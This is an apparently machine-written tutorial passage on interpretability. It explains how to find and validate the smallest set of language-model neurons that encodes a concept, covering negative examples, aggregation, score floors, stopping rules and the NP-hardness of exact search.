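# Finding the smallest set of neurons that encodes a concept, and testing the choice against random sets

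## What it means for a few neurons to encode a concept

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers, with settings learned from training data. Researchers in interpretability study how trained networks work inside, and they often want to know where a network holds a piece of information. They commonly answer by naming a few neurons, for example by saying that five particular neurons encode whether a text is in French.

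Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, traces the practice to inspections of hidden units by Karpathy and colleagues in language models (2016) and by Bau and colleagues in vision models (2017). Later work listed neurons for particular facts and languages. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues turned the search into a routine procedure called sparse probing, which fits a classifier restricted to a few neurons. They ran it for over 100 concepts in seven language models.

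Much of the field has since moved to reading a second network trained on the first, but researchers still make claims about plain neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks units by how well each one separates sentences with a concept from sentences without it, and calls the top-ranked units "concept-selective neurons". Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, cite a 2025 result by Ye and colleagues that thresholded neurons can match learned units on standard benchmarks.

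### Neurons, concepts and probes

A neuron receives a list of numbers *h*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Present language models are transformers. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Here, as in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, "neuron" means one unit of an MLP block, with its activation read just after the nonlinearity. In the gated MLP blocks of models such as Llama and Gemma, the activation is a product of two terms, only one of which goes through the nonlinearity.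 The smallest model Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000.

A concept is a property of the input that people can label as present or absent, such as being in French, being Python code, or ending with the words "social security". The researcher collects many inputs *x*, labels each one, and records the activation $a_i(x)$ of each neuron *i*. If the concept applies to a whole passage, researchers usually average each neuron's activation over the passage, so that each neuron contributes one number per passage.

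A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the label from those numbers, while the network itself stays fixed. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most *k* neurons. For a chosen set *S* it has the form

$$p_S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(c + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\, a_i(x)\right)\right)}, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where training picks the constant *c* and one coefficient $\beta_i$ per neuron. The probe predicts "present" when $p_S(x)$ exceeds one half. A different set needs a freshly trained probe, since the best coefficients depend on which neurons are available. The reason for keeping the probe this simple is that a powerful classifier could work out the concept for itself from scraps of correlated information, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

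$v(S)$ is the trained probe's score on inputs not used in training. This score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "present" predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of inputs with the concept that the probe labels "present").

### The smallest set, and sets that only look smallest

The search has two forms. With a fixed budget, the researcher chooses *k* and asks for the best score:

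$$\max_{|S| \le k} v(S)$$

With a fixed score, the researcher chooses a threshold τ and asks for the smallest set that reaches it:

$$\min |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(S) \ge \tau$$

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) puts a family of explanation problems into this fixed-score form, with input features in place of neurons. Anyone who can solve the fixed-budget problem can also solve the fixed-score one, by raising *k* from one until the best score reaches τ. In most cases there are too many possible sets to check them all, so researchers rely on shortcuts. The researcher also chooses τ, so "the concept takes four neurons" means that four neurons reach the chosen score on these data, and a stricter τ may well need more.

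A minimum set reaches τ with the fewest possible neurons. An irreducible set reaches τ but falls below it if any one neuron is removed. An invented example shows how the two can differ. It has sixty English passages and sixty French ones. The French passages are ten news stories, ten recipes and ten letters from France, and the same number of each from Quebec. Each of five neurons is either on or off, and all five are off for English. Neuron F is on for every French passage from France, and Q for every one from Quebec. N is on for French news, R for French recipes and L for French letters, whichever place they come from. The threshold τ is an F1 of 0.95.

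| Set | French passages found, of 60 | F1 | Reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30 | 0.67 | no |
| N, R | 40 | 0.80 | no |
| F, N, R | 50 | 0.91 | no |
| F, Q | 60 | 1.00 | yes |
| N, R, L | 60 | 1.00 | yes |

The minimum set is F and Q. But N, R and L together are irreducible, because twenty passages are missed if any one of them is dropped. A researcher who found these three and checked that each was needed would report that the concept takes three neurons when it takes two.

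Even a sensible procedure can miss the smallest set. Suppose we start with all five neurons and discard each one that isn't needed. We end with N, R and L if we try discarding F and Q first, but with F and Q if we try discarding the other three first. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes the same dependence on order for sets of input features, and proves that in the worst case the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

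*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines both notions for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. It calls an irreducible circuit "locally minimal" and a minimum one "cardinally minimal". One of its toy examples is a harder case than the French one. The circuit has three components, and removing any one of them breaks it, yet removing a particular two together leaves a single component that reproduces the behaviour by itself. This cannot happen if adding a neuron never lowers the score. A probe nearly has this property on its training data, because training can give a useless neuron a coefficient of zero. On held-out data, an extra neuron can lower the score slightly through overfitting, so removing neurons one at a time is a good but not quite complete check on a set.

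### Why a small set may or may not exist

In the most convenient case, each concept has its own neuron. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cells" for hypothetical cells that respond to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ideal for an image classifier, with one neuron for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons close to this ideal. Some are active on French text and almost nothing else, and one is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go. They do not claim to have proven that such neurons detect only one concept. A French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and ruling out a rare second use would mean searching billions of tokens.

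Often one neuron is not enough, and there are at least two quite different reasons why.

A concept may be a combination of simpler features. A network could represent "living female soccer player" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and soccer. A probe would then do well with all three neurons but badly with only one. "Athlete" might likewise be a union, with separate neurons for separate sports.

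Alternatively, the neurons may be shared between concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. In an early layer of the smallest model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) finds sharing on a similar scale in a middle layer. Most neurons there contribute to patterns for topics, languages and what the paper calls archetypes, so these can be distinguished by the set of neurons but not by a single one.

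Concepts have to share neurons when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Representing *n* concepts in *d* dimensions, with *d* smaller than *n*, is called superposition. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts, because they form six pairs and each concept can activate its own pair. Each neuron is then shared by three concepts. In this example, each input contains exactly one concept, all six occur equally often, and the concept of interest, X, activates neurons 1 and 2. A probe on neuron 1 alone finds every case of X, but two out of three of its positives are false, for an F1 of 0.5. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 add up to 2 for X and to at most 1 for any other concept, so a probe on both with a cutoff of 1.5 makes no mistakes.

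The drawback of superposition is interference. If two concepts occur together, one using neurons 1 and 3 and the other using 2 and 4, the probe gives a false positive for X. Superposition therefore causes the least interference when concepts are rare or exclude one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* found it in small networks when the input features were sparse (mostly absent). Two-word phrases suit it especially well because only one phrase can end at a given token, and Gurnee and colleagues found their clearest real case among them. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things, some more strongly. The sum of the three separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens.

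The smallest set of neurons that encodes a concept depends on the concept and the layer. Gurnee and colleagues see signs of heavy superposition in roughly the first quarter of the layers, and apparently dedicated neurons for broad concepts such as language mostly in the middle layers. A larger model may need fewer neurons for a concept because it has room to give that concept its own neuron, or it may need more because it splits a coarse concept into finer ones, such as capitals for abbreviations and capitals for shouting. If a probe improves sharply between one neuron and three, the neurons may share a code for one concept or encode finer concepts that combine into it, and the improvement alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

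### Why look at neurons at all

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and one could describe the same list in rotated coordinates. Searching for a small set of neurons makes sense only if the original coordinates are special in some way. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis.

The design of a transformer gives little reason to expect a concept to line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum that every block reads from and adds to. The blocks read and write through matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to undo the rotation without changing the function the network computes. A given coordinate would then hold something different.

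A nonlinearity applied to each number separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what the network computes, which gives some reason to expect concepts that need to vary independently to be on different neurons.

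Two comparisons are consistent with the argument. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by a random matrix, trained probes on single coordinates of the result, and found that the original neurons predicted two-word phrases better. Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from MLP activations with circuits built from the MLP block's output, which is computed from the activations by one more matrix multiplication. The circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller. The researchers hypothesize that a privileged basis explains the difference, which is plausible.

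In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 coordinates in its stream and found extreme values concentrated in 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed just as well, and the concentration in the stream disappeared. They tentatively attributed it to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent do not show the effect. Since the concentration appears to be a by-product of the optimizer, it is a weak reason to look for concepts in single coordinates.

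Not everyone uses "neuron" to mean an MLP activation. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched the 192-number embeddings from each layer of TabPFN, a model for tables of data, for units that respond to a single medical diagnosis code. The best unit reached 0.73 on a selectivity scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. Because they did not search MLP activations, their result is weaker evidence about neurons in our sense than the title suggests.

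### Three things "encodes" can mean

Suppose a set of five neurons gives an F1 of 0.95 for French. "These neurons encode French" could then mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, a set of neurons encodes a concept if a probe on those neurons predicts the concept's label on new data. $v(S)$ measures this, and it can be high even for neurons that have no special connection with the concept. In the example with four neurons and six concepts, neurons 3 and 4 are both off exactly when X is present, so a probe with negative coefficients can read X perfectly from them even though neither responds to it.

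Something similar happens in real networks. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean AUROC of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the units of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP block with sparse activity. So a probe can score almost perfectly even if no neuron is devoted to the concept.

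A stronger claim is that the network uses this set of neurons, so that changing their activations changes what the network does with French text. Testing this requires intervening on the neurons. For example, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) switches off Chinese-selective neurons, and the model gets worse at predicting a Chinese sentence but not an English one. Probe scores cannot show this, because later layers may ignore information that a probe picks up easily.

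The remaining claim is that no other set would do as well. People often make this claim unintentionally, because "the neurons for French" suggests it. A high score does not support it, and neither does being a minimum set, because several sets can share the smallest size. In the toy example, X has two minimum sets, each a pair of neurons. Showing that the model uses a set does not settle the claim either, because several different subnetworks can implement the same behaviour, as *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, drawing on work by Méloux and colleagues. Sparse probing is poorly suited to detecting these alternatives, because a search for the fewest neurons tends to leave out a second neuron that carries the same information as the first.

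Held-out scores test whether the concept can be read from the chosen neurons, and switching those neurons off tests whether the network uses them. Comparisons with random sets, exhaustive search and repeated selections test whether other sets do equally well. If most random sets of five neurons also reach 0.95, French can still be read from the chosen five, but finding them tells us almost nothing about where the network encodes it.

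## Preparing the data, the pool of neurons and the stopping rule

Before selecting any neurons, a researcher must decide which examples to label, how to turn a passage into one number per neuron, which neurons to consider, how to score a set and when to stop adding to it. Any of these choices can change which neurons are selected, how many there are and how well they appear to encode the concept.

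### Negative examples

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the intended concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, with politicians' names as the positives. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them refer to people, so a neuron that fires on any person's name does almost as well as one that fires on politicians. If the negatives are only the names of other people, a neuron for politics in general does just as well, because the negatives include no political text, such as "The Democratic Party", that would also make it fire. The negatives therefore need to include examples of every concept the probe could plausibly learn instead, here both other people and political text without politicians.

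Their own datasets follow this advice to varying degrees. For verb tense, all the negatives are verbs. For numerators in mathematical text, half the negatives are denominators and half are random tokens. For a phrase such as "social security", they took 2,000 sequences that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in "social" plus a different word, and 4,000 that end in "security" after a different word. They point out that even this is an easy test, because it leaves out all the other phrases a neuron might respond to. Shabalin and Piotrowski built their negatives the same way, and they selected the neurons described above, whose strongest examples almost never contained the phrase.

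Other features that activate a neuron are hardest to detect when they are rare. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. Suppose, for example, that one token in 1,000 belongs to a title and two in 1,000 belong to a heading, and that the neuron fires only on these tokens. A dataset of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random non-title tokens contains about two heading tokens, so the F1 is about 0.999. In ordinary text, however, two-thirds of the neuron's activations are on headings.

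*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth and deception and finds that they differ most in their training data. One uses a single question, answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and another uses 129,776 responses.

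Researchers can usually spot a bad choice of negatives by running the network on a wide sample of ordinary text and reading what activates the chosen neurons. They can also train the same probe on a network with random weights. That network cannot have learned the concept, so any score above chance comes from regularities in the text. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes on random networks beat chance but did far worse than probes on the trained network.

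### Combining the tokens of a passage

A neuron has one activation per token, but a label often applies to a whole passage of *T* tokens. The usual ways to get a single number from the activations $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,T}$ are

$$a_i^{\text{last}} = a_{i,T}, \qquad a_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}, \qquad a_i^{\max} = \max_t a_{i,t}.$$

Each hides something. Here are three invented neurons on a passage of 100 tokens:

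| Neuron's activity | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 on two tokens in the middle | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 50 on the last token only | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

Taking the mean makes all three neurons look the same, which is why Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns or French verbs. Using only the last token misses the second neuron's activity entirely. The maximum is the same whether a neuron fires once by accident or throughout the passage.

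The argument for using the last token is that each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole passage, as *Follow the Features* (2026) notes. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that each position compresses and filters what came before it, and that pooling across positions recovers signal that no single position retains.

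Comparisons have not settled which method is best. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested the maximum, the mean and the last token in three language models, on the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. The maximum scored 0.04 to 0.10 AUROC below the last token in all six cases, but it was at a disadvantage because they had fitted its probe on last tokens only. The mean was slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), however, the maximum did best on two of three tasks. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the mean and the last token did about equally well on data similar to the training data,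 and the mean did better on other data.

Sadeghi and Becker also read the residual stream, so their result may not hold for MLP neurons. Attention can bring information about an earlier word into the residual stream at the last token, but the neuron that fired on that word won't necessarily fire again there. Using the last token therefore seems natural for a concept that ends at a known token, such as a two-word phrase, but risky for a concept that may appear anywhere.

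There are also two ways to take a maximum, and they can give different results. The researcher can take each neuron's maximum over the passage and then apply the probe, or apply the probe at every token and keep the highest score. In the earlier superposition example, the probe on neurons 1 and 2 wrongly detected X when two other concepts occurred together. If those concepts occur at different tokens, the first method still makes this mistake, because neurons 1 and 2 each reach their maximum somewhere in the passage. The second method avoids it because the two neurons are never active at the same token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the probe's scores over a sliding window and takes the highest average, so a stray high score at a single token has less effect.

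### The candidate pool

Gurnee and colleagues searched one layer at a time. Because the slower methods could not handle layers of more than 10,000 neurons, they kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and only 50 for their exact search.

Restricting the search to one layer keeps it small and makes the result easier to interpret, because in a set that mixes layers, a late neuron may only be repeating what an early one computed. However, this restriction misses combinations across layers, which Gurnee and colleagues think models almost certainly use. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which looks for neurons that predict factual errors, instead ranks all the neurons in the model together and takes the top 4 to 256.

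If the pool is one layer, a sweep over depths can reveal a poor choice of layer. Sadeghi and Becker's AUROC for truthfulness in LLaMA-3.1-8B rises from 0.886 at an eighth of the model's depth to 0.960 a little before the middle. Above three-eighths of the depth, it varies by at most 0.04 for any of their models and concepts. These results are for the residual stream, where information accumulates. Each layer has its own MLP neurons, however, and Gurnee and colleagues observe that concepts tend to be represented only in specific layers, so a search of one preset layer can easily miss the best neurons.

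In models with gated MLP blocks, a neuron can have large positive or negative activations, and the two may occur on different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two candidates, one per sign. A researcher who does this should say so, since it doubles the pool and changes what "five neurons" means.

Filtering neurons by a score that is quick to compute can also discard useful ones, because the score is calculated for each neuron separately. Suppose neuron B's activation is the length of the passage, and neuron A's is the length plus 1 if the passage is French. If French and English passages have the same distribution of lengths, B has the same mean for both and the filter discards it. A is a poor detector alone, since the lengths vary by much more than 1, but A minus B is exactly 1 for French and 0 for English.

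*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes a precaution against this. Its pool of 12 neurons consists of the six with the strongest measured effect on the model's output and the next six by a rougher, gradient-based estimate, so as not to exclude neurons that are weak alone. The precaution is only partial, since the estimate also scores neurons one at a time. A more direct check is to double the pool and search again. If the score rises noticeably, or the search picks neurons that the filter had discarded, the filter was too strict. ("Heuristics for choosing the neurons" compares the filtering scores themselves.)

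### Separate data for selecting, tuning and scoring

A search through thousands of neurons will find some that look good by luck. Suppose 10,000 neurons carry no information about a concept, so each has a 50% chance of classifying any passage correctly. On 100 passages, a typical neuron gets 50 right, give or take 5, but the best of the 10,000 gets about 69. A researcher who selects that neuron and scores it on the same passages will report 69% accuracy, but it will get about 50% on new ones. With 1,000 passages, the best neuron still reaches about 56%. Correlations between real neurons reduce this effect somewhat but don't remove it.

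Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound that shows how the problem grows. They consider the reverse search, for the concept that best fits a given neuron, but the reasoning is the same if the candidates are neurons. With *m* candidates and *n* independent examples, the measured accuracy of every candidate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

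$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043 for one candidate and 0.080 for 10,000. If the candidates are all the sets of five from 10,000 neurons, each with a fixed probe, it is 0.15. These are upper limits, and the typical inflation is smaller, but a search over sets clearly has more room to be lucky than a search over single neurons.

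The remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The researcher filters and selects neurons and fits the probes on the training part, then uses the validation part to choose everything else: the layer, the aggregation, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, and the size of the set. The test part gives the final score and should not influence any earlier step. A researcher can easily break this rule without noticing, for instance by filtering the pool before splitting the data.

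Published studies mostly select neurons soundly but are less careful about selecting the layer. On their main set of 113 tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski ranked neurons on training data and tuned the penalty on a validation slice, but then reported the layer with the highest test score. Gurnee and colleagues also took the highest out-of-sample F1 across layers. With a few dozen layers, this probably inflates the score only slightly. Sadeghi and Becker checked a similar case, choosing among ten layers and six probe directions. Their results barely changed when they chose on one half of the held-out data and reported on the other. Their check does not show that it is safe to choose among thousands of neurons on test data.

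Related examples must also stay on the same side of the split. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness data contain about seven answers per question, and a probe trained on some of them may do well on the others because they share a question. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each person's name at most three times in a dataset, so that a neuron that responds to one famous person could not produce a high score by itself.

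With very few positive examples, splitting the data into three parts may leave too few in each. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) holds none back for validation. The researcher then has to fix the settings in advance, perhaps by tuning them on other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tuned theirs on a small subset of concepts and used the same settings for all the others. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, is another option, as long as the researcher selects the neurons afresh in each rotation.

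Selecting neurons takes a fair amount of data. *RACE* (2026) used 378 programming problems to pick the top 1% of MLP neurons in a four-billion-parameter model, then repeated the selection with fewer problems. The Jaccard similarity with the original choice (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. These figures slightly overstate how well small samples work, because each sample is part of the full set.

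### Scores and their floors

In counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the precision, recall and F1 introduced earlier are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An F1 score means little until we know what a classifier could get without looking at the input. Let *p* be the share of positive examples. A classifier that always answers "present" has precision *p* and recall 1, so

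$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is the best that blind guessing can do. Answering "present" at random with probability *q* gives precision *p*, recall *q* and an F1 of 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), which rises with *q* and peaks when the answer is always "present". The average positive shares in the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues give these floors:

| Concepts | Positive share *p* | F1 of "always present" |
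|---|---|---|
| Natural and programming languages | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Occupations | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Two-word phrases, parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Text formatting, LaTeX | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Sex, living or dead, political party | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An F1 of 0.70 is therefore a good start for a language but close to worthless for a political party. In the earlier example with sixty French and sixty English passages, neuron F detected half of the French ones and scored 0.67, the same as the blind classifier. To compare concepts with different shares, one can rescale the score as (F1 − floor)/(1 − floor), which is 0 for the blind classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

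F1 also depends on *p*, the fraction of positive examples, for probes that score above the floor. A probe that flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives has an F1 of 0.90 when half the examples are positive, and 0.64 when a tenth are.

AUROC avoids this dependence. If *s* is the probe's score before any cutoff, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ are a random positive and a random negative example, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big).$$

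Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of positive examples. But a probe with an excellent AUROC can still be useless in practice. If one example in 1,000 is positive, a probe that detects 90% of positives and flags only 1% of negatives may have a very high AUROC, yet more than nine out of ten of the examples it flags are negative.

AUROC is also noisy when positives are scarce. Yan and colleagues bound its error, for a single candidate, by the square root of ln(2/δ)/(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n*). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.027 if half the examples are positive and 0.43 if only ten are. When the concept is rare, the number of positive examples is a better guide to reliability than the size of the dataset.

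Precision and recall are worth reporting separately because they can reveal a mismatch between the label and the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues searched for passive verbs and found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. When they searched for verbs, they found a neuron with high precision and low recall that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Low precision can also be a sign of superposition, so researchers can use the pattern to decide where to look, but not to establish the cause.

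### When to stop adding neurons

The size of the smallest set depends on the required score, and researchers have several rules for setting that score. The table below shows an invented curve of validation scores for a concept that is present in 20% of the examples. A probe on the full layer scores 0.96, and the standard error of the best score in the table is 0.008.

| Neurons *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
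|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.945 |

Four reasonable rules give four answers:

| Rule | Requirement on this curve | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bend in the curve | gain per neuron drops from 0.07 to 0.015 | 3 |
| Fixed threshold | F1 of at least 0.90 | 4 |
| 95% of the full-layer score | F1 of at least 0.912 | 6 |
| Within one standard error of the best | F1 of at least 0.937 | 16 |

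A fixed threshold suits a researcher who needs a certain performance for practical use. It works poorly across concepts, because 0.90 is much less demanding when the floor is 0.67 than when it is 0.20, and some concepts may not reach it even with the whole layer.

Setting the stopping threshold as a share of the full-layer score adjusts for how well the whole layer encodes the concept. The choice of share is still arbitrary, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses 30, 50 and 70% side by side, applied to the effect of intervening on neurons. For F1, the number of neurons also depends on whether the share is measured from zero or from the floor. Keeping 95% of the distance between the floor of 0.33 and the full-layer score of 0.96 requires an F1 of 0.929, which takes 12 neurons here instead of the six needed when measuring from zero.

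The bend in the curve might reflect how many neurons the network really uses. Gurnee and colleagues think this is plausible for two-word phrases, where they plotted the probe's loss against *k*. Loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart, even when F1 has nearly stopped rising. In their plot it fell steadily until a kink, after which extra neurons didn't reduce it further. But the position of a bend depends on how we draw the graph. If we define it as the point furthest above a straight line between the ends of the curve, the bend in the example is at three neurons with *k* on a logarithmic axis and at four on an ordinary one. Some curves also have no useful bend. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, the score kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, which is good evidence that no small set is enough.

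The rule of one standard error picks the smallest set that is roughly indistinguishable from the best. (Sadeghi and Becker use the same criterion to decide which probe directions count as equally good.) Its weakness is that the answer depends on the amount of data. With four times as many examples the standard error halves to 0.004, and the rule asks for 32 neurons. With a quarter as many it doubles to 0.016, and 12 are enough. A small study will therefore tend to report a smaller set for the same concept. ("Confidence intervals and tests for the comparison" explains how to estimate the error.)

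*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a stricter rule for the units of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to re-express activations with few active units). It counts the units needed to reach the highest F1. On our curve that would be 32 neurons, though the last 16 add only 0.005 to F1.

For a claim about how few neurons a concept needs, stopping at a fixed share of the full-layer score, measured from the floor, seems the most defensible of these rules, because it allows comparison across concepts and does not shrink with the sample. Researchers should fix their rule before seeing the curve, since otherwise they can pick the one that gives the most striking number. Publishing the whole curve takes little effort and lets readers apply a different rule.

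## Why every set cannot be tried, and when exact search works

Having fixed the pool and the stopping rule, a researcher could in principle train a probe on every set of the allowed size and keep the best one. The number of sets of *k* neurons from a pool of *n* is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{k!}$$

Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 neurons in each of its 32 layers. The times below assume that training one probe takes a millisecond. This is optimistic, since their quickest method, picking neurons at random, took about a quarter of a second.

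| Set size *k* | Sets in one layer | Time at 1 ms per probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 16 seconds |
| 2 | $1.3 \times 10^{8}$ | 37 hours |
| 3 | $7.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 23 years |
| 4 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 95,000 years |
| 5 | $9.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 310 million years |
| 8 | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ | $4 \times 10^{18}$ years |

More hardware makes only slightly larger sets feasible. A thousand computers would finish the triples in about nine days but would need 95 years for the sets of four. The search also takes longer if a set can include neurons from different layers. Trying every pair within each of the 32 layers takes 50 days, while trying every pair in the whole model takes more than four years.

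### What NP-hardness means here

An algorithm might find the best set without listing them all, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that it would be fast. In this theory, an algorithm is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

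*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) proves that fitting a target with as few nonzero coefficients as possible is NP-hard. The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem known to be NP-complete. The task in that problem is to decide, given a collection of items and a list of triplets of those items, whether some of the triplets together include every item exactly once.

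Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, spell out how to turn the puzzle into a fitting problem. In terms of neurons, each item becomes a passage, and each triplet becomes a neuron with activation 1 on its three passages and 0 on the others. The target is 1 for every passage. For example, suppose there are six passages and four neurons:

| Neuron | Active on passages |
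|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 |

Adding the activations of A and D gives exactly 1 on every passage. No other pair can fit the target, because two neurons have six active entries in total and can be active on all six passages only if they never overlap. With *m* passages, *m*/3 neurons can fit the target exactly only if their triplets form an exact cover, so a fast algorithm for finding the smallest set that fits would also solve the puzzle.

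The same construction works for a probe if we label the *m* passages French and add one English passage on which every neuron is off. If the chosen neurons are all off on some French passage, the probe receives the same input for that passage as for the English one, so it must get one of them wrong. A perfect score with *m*/3 neurons therefore again requires an exact cover.

So unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast method finds the smallest set for every possible table of activations. Settling for an approximate answer does not help in the worst case either. Gilbert's *Algorithms for sparse analysis* cites a 1997 result by Davis that even getting within a constant factor of the smallest error is NP-hard. When an exact cover exists, the smallest error is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so a method with that guarantee would have to find an exact cover.

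The NP-hardness proof has limited bearing on real layers, because in the proof the number of neurons to select grows with the number of passages. If *k* is fixed at five, the number of sets grows only as the fifth power of the pool size, so listing them all counts as fast in complexity theory, even though it would take 310 million years. For small sets, the practical obstacle is the number of sets, shown in the first table. NP-hardness mostly means that we shouldn't expect a shortcut that works for every budget and every dataset.

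The hardness result is also about the worst case, and Gilbert stresses that the difficulty depends on the particular problem. If the columns of activations are orthogonal (every pair has an inner product of zero), finding the best linear fit is easy. Each neuron's contribution is independent of the others, so one can score the neurons separately and take the top *k*. The problem is hard when columns are nearly parallel, because it is then difficult to tell which of them belongs in the set. Neurons in a trained network are neither orthogonal nor deliberately arranged to encode a puzzle, so running an exact method on a layer may be the only way to find out how hard it is.

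### Why weak neurons cannot be discarded

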